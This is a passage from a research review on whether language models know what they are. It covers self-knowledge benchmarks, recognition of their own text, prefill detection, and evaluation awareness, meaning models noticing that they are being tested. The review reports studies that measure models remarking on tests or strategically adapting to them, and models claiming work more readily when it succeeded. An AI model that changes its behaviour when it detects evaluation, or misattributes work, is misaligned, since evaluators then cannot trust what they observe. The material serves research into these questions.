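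At the time of the interview in 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 54. Evans thought about 90 was achievable and estimated that the best score was rising by about 10 points a year. Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for newer base models.

Scores also rise when the prompt begins with basic facts about the model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), GPT-4o, a chat model, scored 0.50 with these facts and 0.47 without them. For a base model, such a prompt would both supply missing facts and establish that an AI is answering. Telling the model only that the speaker is an AI would help to separate these effects.

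### Why a base model might choose the wrong answer

Suppose the question "When were you released?" has two options, (A) 2020 and (B) 2023. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so B is correct for its base model, but the model could choose A for quite different reasons.

The base model may not know the answer. If its training data ended in 2021, as Evans guesses, it could not report GPT-4's release date. Even if it predicted that an OpenAI language model was answering, its best guess would be 2020, when GPT-3 was released.

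The model may instead predict a human speaker. The question could come from a form for former hospital patients, and if the form was written in 2021, nobody filling it in could have left hospital in 2023. The model would again choose 2020, which would be a sensible answer for the patient.

A base model may also fail to follow the test's format. It can learn that "A" often follows a list of options without connecting the letter to the option beside it, such as a date. It may also not answer at all. Šekrst points out that a base model may continue a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists in its training data.

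Small changes to the question would distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the date each model would choose if it had only one of the problems.

| Version of the question | Lacks the knowledge | Predicts a human speaker | Always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Dates in reverse order | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Opening says that an OpenAI language model is answering | 2020 | 2023 | 2020 |

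A model may have several of these problems at once. The GPT-4 base model probably lacked the knowledge to answer this question, even if it also had other problems, whereas developers can teach a chat model its release date in post-training. Part of the gap between base and chat models therefore comes from asking about facts that pretraining could not have supplied.

Identity leverage has a similar problem. If a base model predicts that a person is responding, it should follow the instruction for humans. The benchmark will mark that as wrong, even though the model interpreted both instructions correctly, because the test assumes a different speaker.

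Format failures can distort scores badly. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 open models on 400 of the benchmark's questions about whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.2 1B gave a readable answer to only 60% of the questions and got 50.8% of those right. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have lowered its score to about 30%, well below chance. Yet a probe of the same model's internal activity separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.873, the highest of the 11 models. Laubrock found the same contrast between probes and answers for authorship.

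### What post-training adds to the score

A chat model's higher score also has more than one possible explanation. Post-training teaches a model the question-and-answer format, makes an AI the default speaker and supplies facts about that AI. It also teaches the model what to claim about itself, whether or not the claim is true. Šekrst cites a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences endorsed first-person claims of consciousness more strongly than models without that training. The finished OLMo 2 chat model, by contrast, usually denied being conscious. Because post-training can push such claims either way, a change in them is not enough to show better self-knowledge.

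Training can also improve one kind of self-knowledge and leave the rest almost unchanged. *Looking Inward* describes a version of GPT-4o trained further to predict its own behaviour. On the benchmark's task of predicting tokens, which closely resembles that training, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Its overall score was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary model and 0.49 for a version with other extra training.

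Evans suggests giving a base model very simple fine-tuning and measuring how much its score rises. Different examples could test different explanations for its gap with a chat model. If examples about geography and cooking, in the benchmark's format, closed most of the gap, the base model's main problem would have been the format. If the score rose only after the examples presented an AI as the speaker, the problem would have been that the model had not expected an AI to be answering. If a gap remained after both kinds of fine-tuning, that would suggest the model lacked the knowledge being tested. Fine-tuning on facts about the model itself would not distinguish these explanations, because it would teach the model the answers.

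### Learning about a chatbot from descriptions

To know about itself without help from the prompt, a base model would have to use facts scattered through its training data. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that Evans worked on, calls this ability out-of-context reasoning and treats it as one component of situational awareness. The paper defines a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers build models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself.

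The last requirement is that the model recognise that what it knows about models applies to itself. Perry's shopper lacks this kind of knowledge while he knows that someone's sack is torn but hasn't realised that it is his own. Berglund and colleagues believed that base models at the level of GPT-3 did not meet this requirement.

Their experiment tested a simpler ability, that of imitating a chatbot from a description alone. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which answers with a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies. Then they gave the models a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether the answer fitted the description.

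The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got 2% right before fine-tuning. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it got at most 6%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the model got 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing other tasks did not help unless the training data also included paraphrases.

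In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot. To answer in German, the model had to combine two facts from separate training documents, "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German". LLaMA-13B had the best average score, at 9%.

With paraphrases and examples of other chatbots, accuracy rose with size among the four GPT-3 models and the two LLaMA-1 models. It also rose with size on a different set of tasks. Some of that rise reflects general ability, because smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

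The experiment does not test situational awareness itself, because the prompt specifies which chatbot to imitate, and the model can't be all seven of them. A perfect score would show that the model can turn a description into behaviour, but not that it can work out which description applies to itself.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that as larger models form a more detailed picture of the world during pretraining, they might learn what kind of model they are and who made them, because this would make the picture more accurate. They say this could happen even if the knowledge did not help with next-word prediction, the only thing pretraining rewards, but their results do not show that it happens.

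The experiment is more relevant to the broader claim that a machine wrote a text. A base model is trained on many articles about how chatbots write. If it can use these descriptions, it might recognise machine text partly from them, and not only from samples. The evidence for this is limited, however. Most such descriptions name the author and then the habit ("ChatGPT overuses this phrase"), while recognising an author requires inferring the author from the habit. Berglund and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not give his name when asked who was mayor of Icardsville in 2014. Samples with a name attached, such as gwern's comments, avoid this problem.

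GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are old models, and later work has extended the result. In the interview, Evans describes fine-tuning models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each contain one input and one output of an unknown function, such as 3x + 1. The experiment tested whether the model could then state the function, which no single document reveals. Most of the results surprised him, and researchers he had asked beforehand mostly expected this kind of reasoning to fail. The ability to infer a pattern spread across many documents is closer to what a base model would need in order to learn the common features of machine text from thousands of unlabelled pages.

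### Recognising a test

Since 2025, much of the research on situational awareness has been about whether models notice that someone is evaluating them. Most of it uses chat models, but the OLMo 3 family has public checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can track this ability from the base model onwards.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator, then tested it on ordinary user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. The base models' internal activity already separated the messages from the benchmark questions to some extent. Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer, and later training stages changed it little.

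Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the models' answers to 1,000 of the honesty questions, three answers each, and judge whether the answers showed awareness of a test. The table adds together two of the judge's categories, explicit awareness and strategic adaptation.

| Stage of training | Weak or ambiguous sign | Explicit awareness or adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.17% | 0.34% |
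| 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 3.57% | 0.17% |
| 7B finished reasoning model | 3.03% | 0.20% |
| 32B base | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| 32B after supervised fine-tuning | 3.30% | 0.07% |
| 32B finished reasoning model | 5.97% | 0.13% |

Signs of awareness became several times more common overall after supervised fine-tuning, but the whole increase was in weak or ambiguous signs. Explicit signs were more common in the base models, appearing in about 16 of 3,000 answers from the larger base model and 4 from the reasoning model made from it. With so few cases, a handful of odd continuations could explain the difference. For example, a base model that drifted from the question into a discussion of benchmarks might well be counted as explicitly aware. The comparison also favours the reasoning models, because writing out their thoughts before answering gives them more opportunity to comment on the question.

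The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether a model would remark on being tested. Changing the model's internal activity directly had more effect. When Heidari and colleagues pushed it towards the probe's "evaluation" side, signs of awareness increased at every stage, including in the base models. This shows that the activity can affect what a base model writes, but not necessarily through a belief about its situation. Heidari and colleagues derived the direction from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so pushing the activity that way may simply make the model more likely to talk about evaluation. Laubrock's study of authorship did not include a similar intervention.

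Recognising a test is also different from knowing that one is taking it. A school mathematics problem looks like a test question, and recognising it as one helps a base model predict a worked solution, which the model may expect a pupil to write. If the model recognised a question as one people use to test AI systems, it might predict an AI's answer. As with the long self-descriptions, that would not be an inference about who wrote the context.

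Recognition can also depend on superficial features. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six smaller models from three families to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial-looking details. In models near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or recalled particular benchmarks. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but they found a similar pattern when they measured which words in the prompt affected the answers of two of the models.

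Evidence is mixed on whether larger models recognise tests more reliably. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that they do, across model families. Manek tested more sizes within each family and found no such pattern. For Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Neither study isolates the effect of size in base models.

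*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) provides the most direct record of how evaluation awareness develops in base models. The researchers gave 444 harmful or adversarial prompts to five pretraining checkpoints, eight times each, and asked for reasoning before the answer. At the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Across the checkpoints, the share of responses in the required format rose from 0% to 68%. A low count at an early checkpoint is therefore almost no evidence about awareness, because the model had not yet learned to write the reasoning that the researchers checked.

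Remarks about being tested were far more common during supervised fine-tuning, probably because the training data contained such remarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts from that stage, for which DeepSeek-R1, another company's chat model, had written the example responses. In 21% of those responses, there was a remark that DeepSeek-R1 might be taking a test.

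## Does a base model recognise its own output?

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested whether a base model and the chat model made from it, both 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, could tell their own writing from a person's. Both models took the same tests, which used material from the Situational Awareness Dataset and three additional sets of summaries.

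### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

For the summaries, the model condensed news articles and Wikipedia passages that already had a human-written summary. For the fourth set, it continued the opening of a human-written text, such as a Reddit post. Ackerman and Panickssery then tested recognition in two ways.

In the paired test, the prompt contained the model's text and another author's, numbered 1 and 2, and a question about which one the model had written. Each pair appeared once in each order, so a habit of answering "1" could not raise the score. In the single-text test, the prompt contained one text and a yes-or-no question. The model scored a point if it gave "Yes" more probability after its own text than after the other author's, so a model that leans towards "Yes" for everything can still get full marks.

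Text length confounded the first results, because in three of the four datasets the chat model wrote more than people did and used length to identify its own text. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. This supports the claim that it can recognise the kind of text chat models write, but gives little evidence that it can recognise its own in particular.

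The base model failed the paired test. The table gives the results of the single-text test against human authors, where guessing would score 50%.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries of Wikipedia passages | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Judging by the published p-values, there were about 400 comparisons for each type of text, so each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The base model's average over all four types is 49.6%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The results therefore rule out more than a very slight ability to answer the question correctly.

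Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model needs experience of its own output to recognise it, and that the chat model gained this experience in post-training. They cite the results from before the texts were trimmed, when the base model responded to the difference in length between the two texts in a pair but tended to pick the shorter one as its own, which was usually wrong. The chat model picked the longer one.

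The base model may have failed because it did not know its own style. This explanation is reasonable and fits the fact that a base model's training data contain none of its own writing. But the model may instead have failed because nothing in the prompt made "you" refer to the network. If it predicted that a person was answering, the shorter text was the better choice, because people had written the shorter texts.

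### What controls the chat model's answers

The chat model could have identified its own continuation in 99% of pairs with a human author by always choosing the text with the lower perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of a text's average surprise, and the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model's own text usually has a lower perplexity under that model than text from other sources.

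The chat model did not follow this rule. The correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choice did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison, and in most comparisons the model did worse than the rule would have. This agrees with the finding that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct classifies famous texts as not its own even though it can predict them almost word for word.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the internal activity behind the answers. They took 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly accepted its own text and rejected the human's, and subtracted the average activity for the rejected texts from the average for the accepted ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they could add or remove.

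Adding the direction in the middle layers made the chat model claim to have written almost any text. For example, the model attributed a report on election lawsuits to a journalist, but answered "I think that I wrote this!" when the direction was added. Subtracting the direction made the model deny authorship just as reliably, and removing it altogether cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only while the model was reading a text, not while it was answering. This also changed whether the model claimed the text, so the direction affects how the model processes a text as well as what it answers.

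The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, full of encouragement and advice. Those at the other extreme were rude or dense with technical terms. These are roughly the styles that post-training rewards and discourages, so "sounds like an assistant" may be a better label for the direction than "self".

The direction was also more active in the base model when it read the self-written texts than when it read the others. But this activity was unrelated to the base model's answers, and removing the direction had no effect. Laubrock likewise found that probes could separate human from AI texts when the models' answers could not. Post-training seems to have taken a distinction that the base model already made and linked it to an answer about "me". Asking the base model questions cannot show whether the distinction affects its ordinary predictions.

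### Why tests of chat models disagree

Other studies of chat models report results ranging from near-total failure to near-perfect success. *Know Thyself?* is near the failure end. Its ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then judged whether each text in the whole collection was their own. Always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate, since nine in ten texts came from other models, but the models averaged only 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

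Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 8% after its own texts and 3% after all others. Under Ackerman and Panickssery's rule it scores 100%, because "Yes" is always more probable after its own text. Under the rule in *Know Thyself?*, which counts the model's actual answers, it answers "No" every time and identifies none of its own texts. Several of the ten models behaved much like this. In one case, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty would not be a good idea.

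To choose the author of a text from a list, a model also needs to know its own name and have reasonable expectations of the other models. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that did not exist yet. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?" The other nine models always named the right family, so ignorance of their names explains only some of the failure. The larger problem was a bias about quality. Between 94% and 98% of all guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts, and the reasoning that the researchers examined often linked good writing with a few famous families. A model with that bias could fail the test even if it could tell the ten styles apart.

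The choice of alternative authors matters at least as much. In *Know Thyself?* the alternatives were all other chat models, so traits that chat models share could not help a model identify its own text. When the alternative is a human, a model only has to recognise machine text. In G.'s test, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct readily attributed its own summaries to itself and assigned a probability close to zero to having written the human ones, though each condition had only about 30 summaries. The human summaries may also have been easy to reject because newsroom summaries follow their own conventions.

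The same model also identified its own base model's summaries as its own, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's smaller chat model could usually tell its base model's text from its own. They note that the small base model's output was sometimes degenerate, which makes it easy to distinguish. If the larger base model wrote cleaner summaries, there would have been few such clues. G.'s result also implies that base model text can contain usable clues to its origin, since a chat model treated one-sentence summaries from the 70B base model and from humans in opposite ways.

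G. also had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write summaries in 22 roles, from librarian to dragon, and then asked the model, in its normal state, whether it had written them. In an initial set of ten roles, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's, although it had written both. When told to be a pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

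G. calls this ability Assistant-recognition. The name fits because the model is comparing a text with how a character would write, and by default that character is the assistant. A base model has no default character, so we should expect it to score low, no matter how much it can infer about where a text came from.

### Noticing words that the model did not write

In a related test, an experimenter inserts words, called a prefill, into a model's answer and checks whether the model notices. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading chat models detect prefills more often than chance when asked, but seldom mention them unprompted. In one experiment, the researchers' software accidentally left hidden formatting tags in the text, and Claude Opus 4.5 used them as evidence that it had not written a passage. Models were also more likely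 to claim work as their own if it had succeeded.

A model can also return to its usual opinion after a prefill without reporting that anyone inserted text. Wang and colleagues found that a style unlike the models' own mainly affected whether they reported an insertion, while an opinion unlike their own mainly affected whether they abandoned that opinion. A model doesn't need to infer who wrote the prefill to return to its usual opinion.

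Chat models can also use information about what they were about to write. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some models check whether their earlier internal activity is consistent with the words that appeared. G. and Lindsey tested this in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with pairs of requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". If the answer to the first request began with the inserted words "Haggis is", the model could report the insertion.

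The experimenters then replaced the stored activity for the first request with activity from the second, so the model had a record of having been asked about haggis. In five of the eight kinds of request, it stopped reporting the insertion. They also tried the reverse swap, letting the model choose a food freely and then giving it the activity for the haggis request. The model reported an insertion that had never happened in all eight kinds of request, although the timing of the swap mattered.

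The base model had much less of a plan for inserted text to violate. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open request from both models, and the base model's answers covered many more topics than the chat model's. When an opening about haggis was inserted after an open request, the chat model was less certain about its next words than when the same opening followed a request for haggis. The insertion had the opposite effect on the base model, probably because it narrowed down the open request. So the base model largely lacks one of the ways a chat model can tell that a text is not its own, at least at the start of an answer.

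### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

Questions about authorship depend on who "you" is, but measurements of uncertainty do not. Entropy is the surprise that a model expects at the next token, averaged over everything that might come:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token is almost certain, it is close to zero.

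G. and Lindsey took answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from five chat models made by different companies. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers recorded its average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. Having every model read every set matters because if Llama's answers had simply been bland, all five models would have found them easy to continue, and Llama would have had no special advantage.

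Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the advantage wherever the text appeared, but it was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to write as pirates or as scientists, each model still had the lowest entropy on its own text.

The advantage grew with model size. Among chat models with about 2 billion parameters, entropy on their own text was roughly the same as on other models' text, or slightly higher. Among those with about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on their own text. Each size class had only two or three models, from companies with different post-training methods, so size may not be the only cause.

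G. and Lindsey tested OLMo 3 32B at each stage of training to find out when the effect arises. The table compares the model's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on text from the five chat models.

| Stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
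| Reinforcement learning | Lower still | Lower still |

The effect therefore appears after training on example dialogues. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference optimisation requires a model to train on text it is generating at the time, so a model can become more certain on its own output without that kind of training. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that training makes the model more confident whenever it writes as the assistant. Its own answers would then contain few surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens would make it more confident still.

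If the cascade fully explains the lower entropy, the model need not represent authorship. Suppose a model tends to explain vaccines in a particular way. Its predictions will be more confident when it reads that explanation than when it reads one from another model that takes a different approach. The lower entropy would then reflect familiarity with the text and would not require any inference about where it came from.

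G. and Lindsey found some evidence that a chat model handles its own text differently from another model's. They kept the model, Llama, and the conversation format fixed, and replaced the assistant's turns with text from Qwen 2.5 3B. The internal activity that tracks surprise and uncertainty then lay along almost entirely different directions. But Qwen 2.5 3B is a far smaller model, so Llama may have been responding to weaker writing.

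### How surprise changes uncertainty

When tokens are sampled from a model's own probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities, by definition. For text from other sources, the average surprise can be higher or lower than the entropy. A model could in principle use this difference to infer a text's source. G. and Lindsey measured how the difference affects the model's next prediction.

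They held a context fixed, added a single token from somewhere in the model's list of candidates, and recorded the new entropy. Then they repeated this with other tokens, from the most likely to the unlikely. If S is the surprise of the added token, H the entropy before it and ΔH the change in entropy afterwards, their results followed an approximately straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

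The slope a measures how strongly the model reacts when a token is more or less surprising than expected. The intercept β is the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as expected.

As an invented example, if the slope is 0.3, β is zero and the entropy is 2 nats, a token with a surprise of 3 nats is 50% more surprising than expected, so the entropy rises by 15%, to 2.3 nats. A token with a surprise of 1 nat lowers the entropy by 15%, to 1.7 nats, and one with a surprise of 2 nats leaves it unchanged.

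The slope was similar for the base model reading web pages, the chat model reading the same pages, and the chat model answering a question. The intercept was near zero in the first two cases and strongly negative in the third, so when the chat model answers as the assistant, its predictions become more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. If β were −0.1 at every step, ten such tokens would reduce entropy to 35% of its starting value.

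G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements at the start of an answer, but the web measurements within running text. The first word of an answer determines much about the words that follow, so some of the negative intercept may come from the position rather than the assistant's role.

The line also explains how entropy changed when the Llama 3.1 70B base model continued web pages. Entropy fell as the text went on at low temperatures, rose at a high temperature, and stayed roughly flat at temperature 1. For example, suppose one token has a probability of 70% and three others have 10% each. The entropy is 0.94 nats, and so is the average surprise of the sampled token at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, sampling picks the most likely token 94% of the time, and the average surprise falls to 0.47 nats. The average surprise is then lower than the entropy at each step, and because the line has a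 positive slope, the entropy falls.

The falling entropy does not establish recognition, because predictable prose by a person, such as the terms of a lease, would have the same effect on the model's predictions. The model may be inferring only that the text's author is predictable. This would point to a machine only to the extent that machines write more predictably than the people who might have written the same page. The flat line at temperature 1 is not evidence against recognition either, since with a zero intercept the formula predicts it whatever the model has inferred about the author.

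### Longer samples from base models

G. and Lindsey's flat line is based on 20 continuations at each temperature. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) used 5,000 for each model and type of text. Base models from four families received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program, then wrote up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose steadily as the models wrote. When the same models read what the human author had written, their average surprise stayed level or fell slightly. The families included Llama 3, up to its 70B version, so model size does not explain the disagreement with G. and Lindsey, but a slow rise could easily go unnoticed in 20 samples.

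*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the rise for GPT-2 and for an older type of network. Cao and colleagues added that increasing model size barely helps with prose. Their fits imply that making a model ten times larger reduces its error on prose by only about 11%, or about 26% in the newer families, compared with about half on computer code.

They attribute this to the many rare words and ideas in human writing. A model has to assign some probability to each of them, though it may have seen some only once in training. Over a long passage it will eventually pick one, and then has to continue from a point it has learned very little about. More training data helps it learn the rare cases it has already seen, but always introduces new ones.

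Base models' rising uncertainty on their own text is the clearest sign so far that they respond to it differently from human writing. It also shows that they differ from an ideal predictor, whose average belief about authorship would not drift. Chat models, by contrast, become more certain on their own text. The base model may have begun to predict a careless author, a damaged web page or a malfunctioning program. It may equally be predicting badly because the context is unfamiliar, without having inferred anything about the source.

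Cao and colleagues also found that post-training lowers entropy. In the largest models, it falls so much that they become more certain than their accuracy on human text justifies. Low entropy alone is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition, even in a chat model. To separate recognition from general overconfidence, we need to compare a model's own text with other models' text.

### What the negative result for base models leaves open

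G. and Lindsey state that base models lack the effect, and they support this with two comparisons. In one, the Llama 3.1 70B base model read the same answers that the chat model had read, and it was about as uncertain on the "self-generated" text as on the rest. But the chat model had written that text, in a style very different from the base model's, so the result doesn't show how the base model would read its own output.

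Only the OLMo comparison used the base model's own output, so the evidence comes from one model and 20 questions. It also lacks the control that made the comparison among five chat models convincing. The OLMo base model read its own raw continuations and the answers of five chat models, and its average entropy was about the same on both. Raw continuations from a base model are probably harder to predict than an assistant's explanation of earthquakes. If so, the OLMo model could have been better at predicting its own text than another model would be, by just enough to offset that difference. Testing this would require another base model of similar ability to read the same texts.

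Both comparisons are also between one model's text and other models' text, so they bear only on the narrowest claim, that the model recognises its own output, and not on the broadest, that it recognises machine-written text in general. A base model that recognised all the texts as machine-written, and adjusted its predictions for all of them, would show no gap between its own text and the others'. Detecting this would have required human answers to the same questions.

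Even with all the right texts, entropy can miss a change in what a model has inferred. Suppose that after "The soup was", a person would write "good" 60% of the time, "hot" 30% and "delicious" 10%, while a machine would write "good" 10%, "hot" 30% and "delicious" 60%. A base model that assigns a 1% probability to a machine author predicts "good" at 59.5% and "delicious" at 10.5%. If it assigns 99% instead, those two figures swap. The entropy is 0.91 nats in both cases, so an experimenter who recorded only entropy could not tell them apart.

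## Which cues in the prompt and the training data point to machine authorship?

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a cue in the prompt favors machine authorship. The training data set the prior odds, but they also determine this ratio, because a model can learn that a phrase or layout goes with machine writing only from text that connects the two. For example, a model trained only on nineteenth-century novels would have no basis for treating the words "as an AI language model" as evidence of machine authorship.

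### Labels

The most explicit cue is a statement that a machine wrote the text, such as a byline or a caption on a sample from GPT-2. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even metadata are only something the model observes, and could be faked or mistaken. A good predictor should therefore trust a label about as much as the accuracy of similar labels in its training data warrants. Some of those labels are jokes or part of a fictional story, and people who pass off machine text as their own leave the label out.

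Researchers could also use labels to measure what a model has inferred. Hubinger and colleagues describe a suggestion by Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds to insert each document's date and web address at random points in the training text, after a special marker. An experimenter could then stop any text, add the marker, and see what date and address the model expects. Adding an author field would also show which author the model expects, without the problem of a byline appearing in an unusual place.

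The clearest measured effect of a label comes from a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study posted on LessWrong in 2024. The base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user's and assistant's turns. When the prompt first described a chat with "an artificial intelligence assistant", it refused all of them. But that introduction also called the assistant helpful and polite, so the mention of AI may not explain the whole increase. Replacing the phrase with "a library assistant" would show how much the mention of AI contributed. The label also describes who will speak next, not who wrote the text so far.

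### Chat formatting

The main experiment in *Base LLMs refuse too* tested the format without that introduction. The researchers gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions, each laid out as a user turn followed by an empty assistant turn. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and the chat models made from them refused 90%.

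These rates count "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" equally with "As an AI", and human assistants also refuse requests, so the rates don't measure how often a model describes itself as a machine. One commenter suggests that refusals are common because people on the web so often write that they can't help and don't know how. Another expects a base model to portray a "henchman" as far less scrupulous than an "assistant", in which case the cue would be the role and not a machine speaker.

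LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because the web pages in its training data date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half the requests, so a base model can learn to refuse in this format without reading ChatGPT's refusals. But its answers were short and blunt, and it sometimes claimed not to understand the request, while the two newer models often refused like a chat model. The newer models may have learned that style from ChatGPT's text, but LLaMA 1 was also a weaker writer in general, which could also explain the difference.

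Base models sometimes identify the speaker, which a refusal alone doesn't do. Bill Yuchen Lin, who built a demonstration for chatting with base models, writes that the Llama 3 8B base model "often" thinks OpenAI built it. In an exchange posted as *Llama-3-8B thinks it is built by OpenAI*, the model says that developers and engineers at OpenAI created it. Lin gives no count, and nobody appears to have published a rate for any base model, so the evidence that chat formatting makes base models call themselves ChatGPT is anecdotal. The demonstration also uses a prompt that leads the model to behave as an assistant, so the format was not the only cue.

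Llama 3 is Meta's model, so the answer is false. This answer would be expected if the model predicted a typical chatbot as the speaker and most of the text about chatbots in its training data was about OpenAI's. The model would then be using general knowledge of language models, without any self-attribution.

The name a chat model gives for itself can depend on the language of the question. In *Who do LLMs self identify as*, about 8% of answers to short identity questions gave a name other than the model's own. Claude Opus 4.8 made this mistake only in Chinese, while Qwen 2.5 models made it often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. The survey suggests that models learn such associations from pretraining data, in which Chinese text by a language model is especially likely to come from DeepSeek.

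An empty assistant turn also suggests that the text is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model given very unlikely text may conclude that it is reading a prompt, since its training data probably contain examples of prompts and their outputs. It might then continue the prompt instead of answering it. Such a model would have inferred that somebody is using a language model, but it could still correctly attribute everything in its context to a person.

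### Dates and web addresses

Hubinger and colleagues expect AI systems to write more of the web in future, so their argument about prior probability implies that a date is also a cue. A predictor should assign a higher probability to machine authorship when prompted for an article from a future year than when prompted for one from the past.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. To see how strong this cue could be, suppose a model gave a page from 2019 the 1 in 1,000 chance of machine authorship used earlier, and a page from August 2026 a 24% chance. Reaching even odds would take 6.9 nats of evidence for the 2019 page and 1.2 for the 2026 page, which is 345 and 58 tokens respectively at 0.02 nats per token.

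A web address could be nearly as useful as a date. In August 2026, the share of pages with machine involvement was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked, such as those of small businesses. For an ideal predictor, a page being in the second group rather than the first adds about 1.1 nats of evidence for machine involvement. Visokay and colleagues also found lower shares on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, and higher shares in English than in other languages.

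Nobody appears to have tested whether a base model has learned any of these patterns. The closest evidence on dates is an informal test by Hubinger and colleagues, who asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it did not reject a report of snow in New York in July.

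Hubinger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model treats text about the future as fiction. If so, a future date could make the model less likely to infer a machine author, because people have written nearly all the fiction set in the future. The argument that future text is often machine-written works only if the model accepts the date as real. Hubinger and colleagues tested a post-trained model and report no counts, so for base models the evidence for the date cue is even weaker than the anecdotes about chat formatting.

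### Repetition loops

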